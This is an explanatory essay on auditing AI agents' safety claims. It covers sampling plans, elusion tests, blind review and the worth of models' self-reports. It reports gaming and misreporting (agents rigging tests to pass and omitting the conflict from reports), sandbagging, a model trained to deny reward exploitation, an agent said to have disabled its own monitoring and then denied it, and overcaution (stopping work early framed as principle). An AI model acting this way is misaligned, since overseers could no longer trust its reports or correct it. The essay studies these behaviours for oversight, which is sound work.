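Software that picks out unusual transactions has made this problem more common in financial audits. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) therefore require an auditor who tests selected items to decide whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement in the remaining items. In the running example, those are the 98,210 sessions that the judge cleared.

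### The zero-failure rule

The simplest sampling plan accepts a claim only if people find no failures in the sample. If a share p of sessions is bad, a randomly chosen session is good with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the auditor needs this to be at most 5% when p is at the ceiling:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a ceiling of 1%, the auditor needs 299 clean sessions. For a small ceiling p, the number needed is close to 3/p, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, a clean sample of 299 would occur at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

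AS 2315 gives an example that fits this rule. If the tolerable rate is 5% and a sample of 60 items contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of that size would contain no deviations 4.6% of the time. If the sample contains two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. At the same true rate, a sample would contain two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time.

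The rule works badly when the expected rate is close to the ceiling. To support the company's 1.5% claim, the auditor would need 199 clean sessions. But the true rate is 1%, so a random sample of 199 would be clean only about 14% of the time, and the company would usually fail even though its claim is true.

The auditor can instead read a larger sample and allow some bad sessions in it. To have an 80% chance of accepting the claim when the true rate is 1%, and at most a 5% chance when it is over 1.5%, the auditor would need to read roughly 3,200 random sessions and accept the claim if no more than 36 were bad. At ten minutes each, that takes more than 530 hours. (The 80% is the plan's *power*.)

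### Sampling the sessions the judge cleared

The judge has divided the sessions into a small group with many failures and a large group with few. If people read all 1,790 flagged sessions and confirm 800 as bad, the company's claim holds only if the judge missed at most 700 others, or 0.71% of the sessions it cleared.

The zero-failure rule requires the auditor to read 419 randomly chosen cleared sessions and find no misses. The judge missed 200, or 0.2% of the cleared sessions, so a sample of 419 would contain at least one miss 57% of the time. The plan would therefore reject a true claim more often than not.

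Allowing a few failures solves this but requires more reading. Each plan below has at most a 5% chance of passing if the judge missed more than 700 bad sessions.

| Bad sessions allowed in the sample | Cleared sessions to read | Chance of passing if the judge missed 200 |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0 | 419 | 43% |
| 1 | 664 | 61% |
| 2 | 882 | 73% |
| 3 | 1,086 | 82% |

With the last plan, people read 2,876 sessions, including the flagged ones. That is only about 10% fewer than the 3,200 in a plain random sample of similar power. But they also confirm 800 incidents, which the company can investigate, while the random sample would find about 32.

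The auditor has to choose a plan before reading any sessions, because someone who started with 419 sessions and moved down a row after each failed test would have about an 11% chance of accepting a false claim at the boundary, instead of the intended 5%.

Even when the number of failures is within the allowed limit, the auditor must investigate the nature and cause of each one under ISA 530. If all three bad sessions involved the same misread instruction, the auditor might search for other sessions with that instruction and read those too. The company may argue that a failure was a one-off, but under the standard, true anomalies are expected to be extremely rare, and the auditor needs a high degree of certainty before treating a failure as one.

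If the auditor needs only the overall rate of bad sessions, people could read a random 200 of the flagged sessions and a random 1,000 of the cleared ones instead of every flagged session. The auditor would then average the rates in the two groups, weighting each by the total number of sessions in its group. In the running example, this gives an interval of about 0.7% to 1.3%, as narrow as that from a plain random sample of about 4,200 sessions. The interval is rough because the cleared sample would contain only about two bad sessions. The correction formulas in the previous section are other ways to combine the judge's verdicts with human labels.

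### The elusion test

For years, lawyers have sampled the documents that software leaves out. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and large companies use keyword searches or trained classifiers to find them among millions of files. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois called the documents that a search leaves out the *null set*, and the share of them that is relevant *elusion*. Lawyers can estimate elusion by reviewing a sample of the null set. The company objected that this would be expensive but offered no evidence, and the judge found such a sample reasonable.

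A search can have a low elusion rate (the share of left-out documents that are relevant) and still miss many relevant documents. The company in *In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million. Sampling put elusion between 0.55% and 1.33%, and the relevant share of the whole collection between 1.37% and 2.47%. At the midpoints of those ranges, elusion was below 1%, but the keywords missed about 147,000 of 374,000 relevant documents, or nearly 40%.

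In 2013, the judge let Biomet keep its method. Starting again with better software would have cost the company at least a million dollars, and the judge thought the sampling suggested that a new search would find a comparatively modest number of additional documents. An auditor couldn't accept the company's claim for those reasons, because the cost of checking a claim doesn't affect whether it is true.

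Another early case, *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, had a higher elusion rate than Biomet, but the software probably missed a smaller share of the relevant documents because a much larger proportion of the collection was relevant. According to eDiscovery Daily's *Is 31,000 Missed Relevant Documents an Acceptable Outcome?*, the software selected 173,000 of 1.3 million documents. Lawyers found about 80% of a sample of 400 selected documents to be relevant, and about 2.9% of a sample of discarded ones to be possibly relevant. At those rates, the software found about 138,000 relevant documents and missed about 33,000, or 19% of all relevant documents.

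An auditor should therefore convert the elusion rate into a number of sessions. In the running example, an elusion rate of only 0.2% means 200 missed sessions, a fifth of all the bad ones. Adding these to the 800 confirmed flags gives 1,000 bad sessions, which is the total that the company's claim is about.

### Mistakes outside the discarded pile

Reviewers can also wrongly reject a document that the software correctly selected, and a sample of the documents the software discarded won't reveal this. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. A sample of the discarded documents contained no relevant ones, so the software reported that the review had found 100% of the relevant documents. When an expert checked a random sample of the whole collection without seeing the earlier decisions, the figure was 64%, because contract reviewers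 had marked many relevant documents as irrelevant.

Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents in a set of 45,004 from a public opioid archive, while a team of 24 people working with an older kind of classifier found 64%.

The ACEDS article is by a consultant who has advised plaintiffs in such disputes, and plaintiffs benefit from stricter checks. But judges have reached similar conclusions. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025) reports on a 2025 ruling in a case over insulin prices. The court refused to let Express Scripts exclude quality-controlled documents from its validation sample. The judge was concerned that the results would be "opaque and potentially unreliable".

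The court ordered Express Scripts to follow the method in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a 2018 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The method requires random samples from three groups: 500 documents that the review identified as relevant, 500 that a person rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded before anyone read them. The lawyers scale up the results from each group to estimate *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Recall is the same measure as a model judge's sensitivity.

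The order describes recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but doesn't treat that range as a pass mark, because it also matters how important the missed documents are. Similarly, an auditor would want to know whether a missed session involved a temporary file or a live database.

In the running example, the three groups are the confirmed flags, the flags people dismissed and the sessions the judge cleared. Reviewers who catch 90% of bad sessions would wrongly dismiss 80 of the 800 correct flags. Those 80 would be missing from the auditor's total, and the auditor could not find them by sampling cleared sessions. Having a second person reread some of the dismissed flags would reveal the problem.

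### Sampling by the judge's score

If the judge gives a probability with each verdict, the auditor can use it to divide the cleared sessions further. ISA 530 calls this *stratification*, and each group is a *stratum*. It usually reduces the sample the auditor needs, because items within a stratum are more alike. Accountants often stratify by an item's value, or by a sign of risk such as the age of an unpaid bill. The judge's probability could serve as a similar sign of risk.

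Suppose 8,210 of the cleared sessions have doubtful scores and the other 90,000 look safe. If 150 of the 200 missed failures are in the doubtful group, people who read 600 sessions from that group would find about 11 failures. If they instead read 600 sessions drawn from all the cleared ones, they would find about one.

The auditor may then read too few of the sessions that look safe. A judge that misreads an instruction the same way the agent did may be confident that the agent had permission, and its worst mistakes would then be in the safe group. If that group contained 700 bad sessions, a sample of 50 would miss all of them about two times in three.

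Results from one stratum support conclusions only about that stratum, so checking many doubtful sessions can't make up for checking too few safe ones. If people read 50 safe sessions and find no failures, the safe stratum could still contain up to about 5,200 failures at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that it contains fewer than 500, they would have to read 538 sessions and find no failures. The auditor should first set a minimum number of safe sessions to read, then use the scores to choose any additional sessions.

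### Keeping the verdict from reviewers

All these calculations assume that reviewers recognise a bad session when they read one. They may be less likely to if they know the judge has cleared it. Suppose the judge missed 700 bad sessions, and reviewers overlook half of those they read because they trust its verdict. The plan that allows three failures in 1,086 sessions would then pass about 46% of the time instead of 5%.

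The *Broiler Chicken* order guards against this with *blind review*. The lawyers combine all 3,000 sampled documents into one set, and an expert on the case reviews them all. The expert may have worked on the original review, but must not be shown which group a document came from or how anyone had classified it.

If the sample contains only cleared sessions, reviewers who know how it was chosen know every verdict, even when the verdicts are hidden. ACEDS lists this knowledge as a possible source of bias in elusion tests. An auditor can avoid the problem by shuffling together the earlier plan's 200 flagged sessions and 1,000 cleared ones. The company's staff should not see which sessions are in the sample until the reviewers have finished.

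There is less evidence on how strongly reviewers defer to a verdict. ACEDS cites a 2024 study in which elusion-based estimates of recall were, in some comparisons, 16 to 36 percentage points higher than estimates from all three groups. Neither that gap nor the gap between 100% and 64% in the Redgrave study measures deference alone, because both include ordinary mistakes in the first review as well as any deference in the second.

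An auditor could directly measure how much reviewers defer to the judge by showing them known bad sessions that the judge has cleared, including planted ones. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would see the judge's verdicts and the other half would not. If the blind reviewers caught 90 out of 100 and the others caught 60, the auditor would have good reason to hide the verdicts and to distrust earlier labels from reviewers who had seen them.

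### Failures too rare for sampling

A ceiling of 1.5% may be acceptable for minor oversteps, but not for wiped databases. Under the zero-failure rule, the number of sessions people must read grows quickly as the ceiling falls. The times assume ten minutes per session and about 2,000 working hours a year.

| Ceiling to support at 95% confidence | Clean sessions needed | Reading time for one person |
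| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 25 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 250 years |

If exactly one of last quarter's 100,000 sessions wiped a customer's database, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 3.2% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, people would have to read 95,000 sessions. Even if they read all 100,000 and found no such failure, that would only support a failure rate below about 1 in 33,000 for future sessions, assuming the agent and its work stayed the same.

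A model judge can read every session, so it may find a rare failure that a human sample would miss. But when it finds none, the auditor needs to know how often it would miss one. There may be no real failures to test it on, so the auditor may have to plant some. The judge would have to catch 299 planted failures in a row to show at 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of failures like those, and real failures may look different from the planted ones.

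Evidence about what the agent can do is more useful here. If the agent's account has no permission to delete live databases, an auditor can test that restriction by checking the account's settings and trying the command on a copy of the system. If the account has that permission, the auditor can report that a sample of 3,200 sessions contained no such deletion, but can't conclude from this that the risk is negligible.

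## What is a model's assessment of itself worth?

Some failures are too rare to appear in any sample an auditor could practically collect, so the auditor may be tempted to ask the agent whether it would ever wipe a database. An auditor could ask a model to predict its behaviour, report what it has just done, describe its internal states, or review a report about itself. These tasks require different knowledge, so a model may do one well and another badly.

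### Predicting its own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well nine models predict their own behaviour, using nine sets of tests on behaviours including lying under pressure, cheating and breaking company policies. It measured how often each model showed a behaviour in different situations, then asked the model to predict those rates. For example, one set measured how often a model gives up a correct exam answer when the user objects. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every exam subject, but its real rate varied between subjects.

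The table shows how well several methods predicted which situations would produce more of a behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions matched the measured rates perfectly, and 0 would mean they were no help.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
| --- | ---: |
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
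| The model, about which of two situations would affect it more | 0.22 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. Its answers matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. The answers were also flattering, because where a high rate would be harmful, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

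In the tests of whether agents follow company policies, up to 97% of the measurable variation was specific to the model, although in some other tests models behaved so similarly that there was little to know about any one of them. Even after seeing material from the company policy tests, models predicted their own behaviour in them with correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22. They saw only the start of each task, so part of the difficulty was forecasting a long interaction. The most advanced models were not detectably better at predicting themselves than smaller ones, although the study could have missed a small improvement.

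An agent's promise that it would never delete a customer's data is therefore mostly a description of how AI assistants are supposed to behave. If the auditor can't test the agent directly, measurements of similar models are better evidence.

Asking the same question many times doesn't help either. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each model a 300-item questionnaire 30 times. The answers were highly consistent. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing on the same five traits, the average correlation between their ratings and the models' self-descriptions was only 0.09. The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait people rated most reliably.

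Three model judges also rated the writing. On one trait, responsiveness (roughly, how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Differences in length and formatting did not explain this. Contreras calls the result suggestive, since it appeared on only one of five traits and was only just statistically significant before correction for multiple tests. If it holds up, the judges' ratings and the models' self-descriptions may reflect the same picture of a good assistant. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a judge's agreement with a self-description as independent corroboration, and should compare both with human ratings.

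A model's stated refusal to cheat may also fail to predict whether it will cheat. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 200 written dilemmas each, such as whether to skip a failing test so that the results would look clean. GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and two Claude models never chose the shortcut. Each model then did 120 runs of coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so an honest solution could not pass every test. The Claude models never cheated, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 runs and Kimi K3 in 83. An auditor could not have used the dilemmas to tell which of the four models would cheat, because all four had given the same answers.

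Unclear instructions probably caused much of the cheating. The agents were told to follow the specification, but also that a solution would be accepted when all tests passed. When the researchers added that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, no model cheated in 280 further runs. This makes the cheating less sinister, but the dilemmas still failed to predict it.

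### Reporting what it did

Reporting should be easier than predicting, because an agent that has just finished a task can draw on the transcript. Ozer and Nti had two model judges compare the agents' reasoning with their final reports in all 467 runs where an agent cheated. The reasoning identified the conflict between the test and the specification in 97% of these runs. The final report explained the conflict clearly in 30% of runs and disclosed it at least partly in 55%. In 34% of runs, the reasoning identified the conflict but the report omitted it or misrepresented the code.

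Disclosure varied widely between models. Kimi disclosed at least part of the problem in all 83 of its cheating runs, while Gemini 3.6 Flash explained it clearly in none of its 120. In many reports, the agent stated that all the tests passed, which was true because it had written code to make them pass. An auditor who checked only whether that statement was true would have found nothing wrong. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, and GPT-5.6 was both a judge and one of the models being judged.

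An agent can also deny what it did. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried in 2025 to make GPT-5 Thinking's reports more honest by training it to write *confessions*. After some answers, the model receives a prompt to list the instructions its answer should have followed, how well it followed each one, and anything that was unclear. A second language model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness, and that score alone determines the reward for the confession. A model that cheated on the task keeps whatever reward the cheating earned, and can earn more by admitting it.

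*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why rewarding honest confessions could work even if the scoring model makes mistakes. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more reward on average. A false confession might also fool the scoring model half the time, but an honest one is easy to write and verify, since it can point to the code that cheats. If the scoring model accepts honest confessions more than half the time, they earn more reward on average than false ones.

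OpenAI tested this with writing tasks that set the number of words in each sentence, and deliberately used a grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to print false word counts after its sentences, and the grader caught fewer violations as training went on. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all the violations.

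The argument is less convincing for failures that the scoring model can't recognise. The judge in the running example passes 80% of the failures in its blind spot. If the scoring model accepted false claims of compliance at that rate, it would have to accept more than 80% of honest admissions for honesty to score higher. It might, because an admission points to the failure, but a word-counting task can't show whether it would.

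The error rates also need careful reading. Analytics Vidhya's *How Confessions Can Keep Language Models Honest?* (2025) reports that hidden failures averaged 4.4% across all categories and reached 7.6% for hallucinations (made-up facts). The hallucination figure is a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess:

| Share of responses in five hallucination tests | Confessed | Did not confess | Total |
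| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 7.6% | 46.8% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% | 53.2% |

The model hallucinated in 46.8% of its responses and failed to confess in 7.6%, so it left 16% of its hallucinations unconfessed. It also confessed to a hallucination in 21% of the responses that had none. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives 2.9% instead of 7.6%, but its shares for the four combinations of hallucinating and confessing then add up to only 95.3%. The other three shares used here come from that paper.

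Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that it had broken an instruction. The results got worse on a test of *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly, here to stay below a score that would block the model's release. In most cases where the confession seemed to miss the sandbagging, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say why. That omission would matter a great deal to an auditor, because deliberate failure is much more worrying than ordinary error.

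They also report that when models leave something out of a confession, the cause is more often confusion than deliberate misbehavior. This is reassuring about the models' honesty, but it limits what confessions can add to an audit. An agent that deleted a branch because it misread the user's instruction will probably report that it followed the instruction. For such failures, the agent's report is likely to be even less useful than the verdict of a judge that shares some of the agent's blind spots.

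### Describing its internal states

A company might cite an agent's statement that it never intended to exceed its permissions. To check this, an auditor would need to know what was happening inside the model. Researchers have avoided that problem with *concept injection*. They add a pattern that represents a concept to the model's internal activity, so they know it is there, then ask whether the model notices an injected thought. In control trials, they add nothing.

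*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with this method. Models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept before writing anything from which they could have inferred it. But the paper warns that the rest of a model's answer may be made up.

The hit rates vary widely:

- In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma3-27B detected 38.2% of injections on average across 500 concepts. It detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. When it did detect an injection, it named the right concept between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on how detectable the concept was.
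- *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) scored three smaller models on whether they gave the correct position in an injection test. They did so in 48% to 84% of trials for one group of concepts, and in 2% to 21% for another.
- In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept. Apples were a popular guess.

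How researchers ask also matters. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found that a Qwen model reported only 0.3% of injections by default, although its internal activity contained clear signs of them. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An auditor who had asked the default question would have received a denial almost every time, whether or not there had been an injection.

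These experiments show that some models have some access to their internal states. But the researchers knew the right answer because they had injected the concepts themselves, and concepts such as garlic and thunderstorms are much simpler than an intention to deceive. Nobody has a comparable way to check what an agent intended during a real coding session. An auditor can use an agent's account of its motives to decide which parts of the transcript to read, but doesn't know how often such accounts are wrong.

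### Reviewing a report about itself

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report it published with the model, has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment", as does its system card for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Mythos Preview, a closely related model, did both reviews, so they are not strictly self-assessments.

Anthropic gave the reviewer a near-final draft of the card's alignment section, which covers whether the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The reviewer could also read many of the company's internal Slack channels and direct other agents to search them. Anthropic asked the reviewer whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out important concerns, and asked it to write a short opinion for publication. Anthropic told the reviewer to avoid earlier reviews because, without that instruction, the reviewer had found them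 and written something very similar.

The reviewer found the Opus 4.8 draft broadly accurate but made several criticisms. The most important concerned *training-gaming*, in which a model behaves well during training only to get a good score. Opus 4.8 had increasingly speculated about how graders would assess its work, though according to the draft this had not affected its outward behaviour. The reviewer pointed out that there was no specific test for training-gaming. The reviewer also asked Anthropic to bring together scattered evidence that the model sometimes stopped work early and presented stopping as a matter of principle. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming, but it is unclear from the card whether Anthropic changed the draft in response.

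For Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes a change to the review itself. The reviewer's first version raised two regressions in how the model responds to suicidal users, and a concern that the draft said too little about leaks of confidential information. The reviewer revised it after a brief conversation with a human about what the section was meant to cover. Anthropic explains that it has historically treated responses to suicidal users as outside the section's scope, and that the reviewer looked into the leaks and concluded that they had not become more common overall. The published review still notes that some wording was gentler than in the internal discussions.

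Those may be good reasons, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the dropped concerns. But an auditor would not let a company discuss an opinion with its reviewer and then publish the revised version as independent assurance. Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote its instructions and controlled what it could read.

The reviewer's criticisms are more useful than its overall verdict. An outsider can read the Opus 4.8 card and see whether it includes a test of training-gaming. The reviewer's statement that it found nothing false is much harder to check, because outsiders can't read the Slack channels and don't know how often this reviewer misses an omission. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the related concern that the card's evaluators come largely from one model family and may agree because they share assumptions. An auditor with access could test the reviewer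 by deleting known findings from a copy of the draft and counting how many deletions it notices.

### Why an admission is worth more than a denial

Suppose the agent in the running example ends every session by stating whether it exceeded its permissions. It reports a violation in 300 of the 1,000 bad sessions and, by mistake, in 500 of the good ones. People could read all 800 transcripts in about 133 hours and confirm the 300 real incidents. The transcripts would then be the evidence for those incidents, so the agent's honesty would no longer matter. If people confirmed more than 1,500 such reports, that would show the company's claim was false without any further sampling.

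The admissions could also expose weaknesses in the model judge, because they don't depend on which sessions it flagged. If the judge had cleared 120 of the 300 confirmed sessions, its sensitivity on sessions like these would be 60%, below its average of 80%. The auditor would still need other bad sessions to test how well the judge catches misread instructions, since the agent would rarely admit to those.

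The other 99,200 sessions end in a denial, and 700 of them are bad. The agent denies wrongdoing in 70% of bad sessions and 99.5% of good ones, so a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 and lowers the odds that a session is bad by about 30%. Like the judge's clearances, these denials can't support the company's claim until people have read a sample of them.

If an unsafe agent would deny wrongdoing as often as a safe one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the denial is worthless as evidence. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, studied a model that Anthropic had designed as a test for auditors and trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward system without ever admitting it. When the researchers asked the model to review its own answers, it always denied exploiting the flaws, whether or not it had. It had been rewarded for lying, whereas a manager who signs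 a false representation letter may face consequences.

Some denials, however, are worth something as evidence. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, the model failed to confess in 16% of the responses with a hallucination and correctly confessed nothing in 79% of those without one. A denial was therefore about 0.2 times as likely when there was a hallucination as when there wasn't, the same ratio as for a "clear" verdict from the judge in the running example. But the tests were meant to make the model misbehave, not to give it a reason to lie about the misbehavior afterwards. An auditor could rely on that ratio only if an agent with something to hide would confess as readily as this model did.

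### What honesty training would have to show

Supporters of honesty training can reply that a model's denials count for little only because today's models have not learned to report reliably on themselves. Dietz and colleagues offer the best evidence for this. They trained an add-on, called an honest persona, that switches on after the model has answered and reviews the answer. With the add-on, the same model that had never admitted anything flagged 96.6% of its bad answers and cleared 95.3% of its clean ones. An ordinary Llama model reviewing the answers from outside flagged only 46.1% of the bad ones.

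A clean verdict from the honest persona would lower the odds of a bad answer about 28-fold. The outside model did much worse because it had no information about the invented flaws, while the honest persona could use what the model had learned about them. Self-assessment may therefore be most valuable for misconduct that a model has information about but an outsider can't see.

The result comes from one model with deliberately installed misbehaviour. The researchers trained each version only once, tried two to four prompts for it, and reported the best. At the same error rates, the honest persona would flag about 5,600 of the 100,000 sessions in the running example, and only 17% of those would be bad.

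Small changes to honesty training can also have large effects. *Self-report fine-tuning* teaches a model to acknowledge factual mistakes in short dialogues, and models trained this way have later revealed hidden objectives when questioned. The original method trained models to admit to wrong answers they had never given. *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on-policy* describes an attempt to remove an unwanted side effect by changing the source of the wrong answers. The change removed the side effect but made the training less effective, and the researchers found little conclusive evidence as to why.

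To rely on a trained agent's denials, an auditor would need to know how often it denies real failures, with separate figures for deliberate misconduct and honest mistakes. The tests should include cases where an untrained version of the agent would lie, because otherwise they can't show that training made the agent honest. Some of those lies should be ones that researchers did not induce. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored models for this purpose. It asks a model whether its last answer was inaccurate or left out key facts, and has a separate category for replies that avoid the question. Auditors should also count such replies separately, because they neither admit nor deny a failure.

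The auditor would also have to find out how the developer uses the admissions. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. Such training favours models that behave well, but also models that misbehave and stop confessing. Retraining can also change the behaviour itself. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own conduct, that conduct changed, so the models' predictions partly described their earlier versions. The auditor would therefore need new measurements after retraining, as with a model used as a judge.

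To show with 95% confidence that an agent denies fewer than 5% of one kind of failure, the auditor would need 59 known failures of that kind, and the agent would have to admit all of them. The auditor could plant failures to reach that number, but the agent might recognise them as tests and be more honest than usual. Bad sessions that people find in a random sample avoid this problem because the agent made its statements before anyone selected those sessions. However, the earlier sample of 2,000 sessions would supply only about 20 of them, and even if the agent had admitted all 20, it could still be denying up to 14% of its failures.

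## Would today's AI safety assessments pass as audits?

The alignment section of Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 relies heavily on verdicts from other Claude models, so it is a good case for applying the rules of audit evidence. Anthropic calls its main test an "automated behavioral audit", by which it means an automated search for bad behaviour. It doesn't present the card as an audit, and no outside party gives an opinion on the test's result.

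### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to tell readers how much an audit took on trust. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- At *AAL-1*, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly draws conclusions about one particular system. This is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for the most capable AI systems.
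- At *AAL-2*, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. They recommend this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- At *AAL-3*, the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- At *AAL-4*, the evidence is strong enough to rule out material deception by the company.

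The top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. In the running example, an auditor at AAL-1 might accept the 100,000 transcripts that the company exported. At AAL-2, the auditor might copy the transcripts directly from the server and interview the staff who run it. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to show that the company had not run the agent on other machines that kept no logs.

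The levels mostly concern access and trust, which are separate from the accuracy of a model judge. An auditor could have full access to the company's servers and still use a judge that catches only 22% of bad sessions.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share with the auditor. This would itself produce model-generated evidence, and the auditor would have no original to compare it with. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting a few members of the audit team see sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Those members could check a random sample of the summaries against the originals.

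### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. It doesn't require an independent audit, though an earlier version of the bill would have required one every year from 2030 before lawmakers removed that provision. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also centres on published safety plans and incident reports.

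*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, compares three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

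None of the provisions described here sets a standard for evidence that language models generate. An evaluator working under them would still have to decide how much testing a model judge needs.

### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8

In the main test, an *investigator* model tries to get the target to behave badly. It can write the target's instructions, play a user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. Anthropic gave a largely handwritten list of about 1,300 scenarios to two investigators, Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals. That makes about 2,600 investigations per model tested, and one investigation can contain dozens of separate conversations.

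Most of these conversations are entirely simulated. In some, the target works on a real but isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's code and the start of a real staff session. Anthropic added 23 scenarios that start from real sessions in which the model would have had an especially good opportunity to undermine the company or its safety work.

A second test measures how closely the model follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. Anthropic picked 40 areas where following the constitution means acting differently from a generally well-behaved model. An investigator held about 25 conversations on each area.

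The card's comparisons with other developers' models use results from Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains. Petri works like the main test, but it has fewer scenarios and simulates all users and tools.

| | Main test | Constitution test | Petri |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run by | Anthropic | Anthropic | Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute |
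| Size, per model tested | About 2,600 investigations | About 1,000 transcripts | 346 scenarios |
| Judges | Claude models | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Scoring | Several dozen measures, up to 10 points | 15 dimensions, from −3 to +3 | Six measures, averaged over the judges |

Opus 4.8 did well on all three. In the main test, it improved on Opus 4.7 on most measures and roughly matched Mythos Preview, a more capable model. It was best or statistically tied for best on all 15 dimensions of the constitution test. On nearly all of Petri's measures, it appeared to be the best-aligned publicly available model.

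### Relevance: partly met

Many of Anthropic's claims are comparisons, such as the claim that Opus 4.8 takes fewer reckless actions than Opus 4.7. Running both models through the same scenarios is relevant to such claims, but much less relevant to how often Opus 4.8 oversteps in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose many of the scenarios to provoke unusual behaviour. If the company in the running example ran a test like this, the auditor would learn how its agent behaves in 1,300 edge cases, but not whether more than 1.5% of last quarter's sessions were bad.

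Average scores also hide how serious the failures are. Suppose one model gets the worst score, 10, in 26 of 2,600 investigations and the best score, 1, in the rest. Its average is 1.09. A second model that scores 2 in 260 investigations and 1 in the rest averages 1.10. The first model looks slightly better even though it failed severely in 1% of its investigations. An auditor would need the number of investigations at each score.

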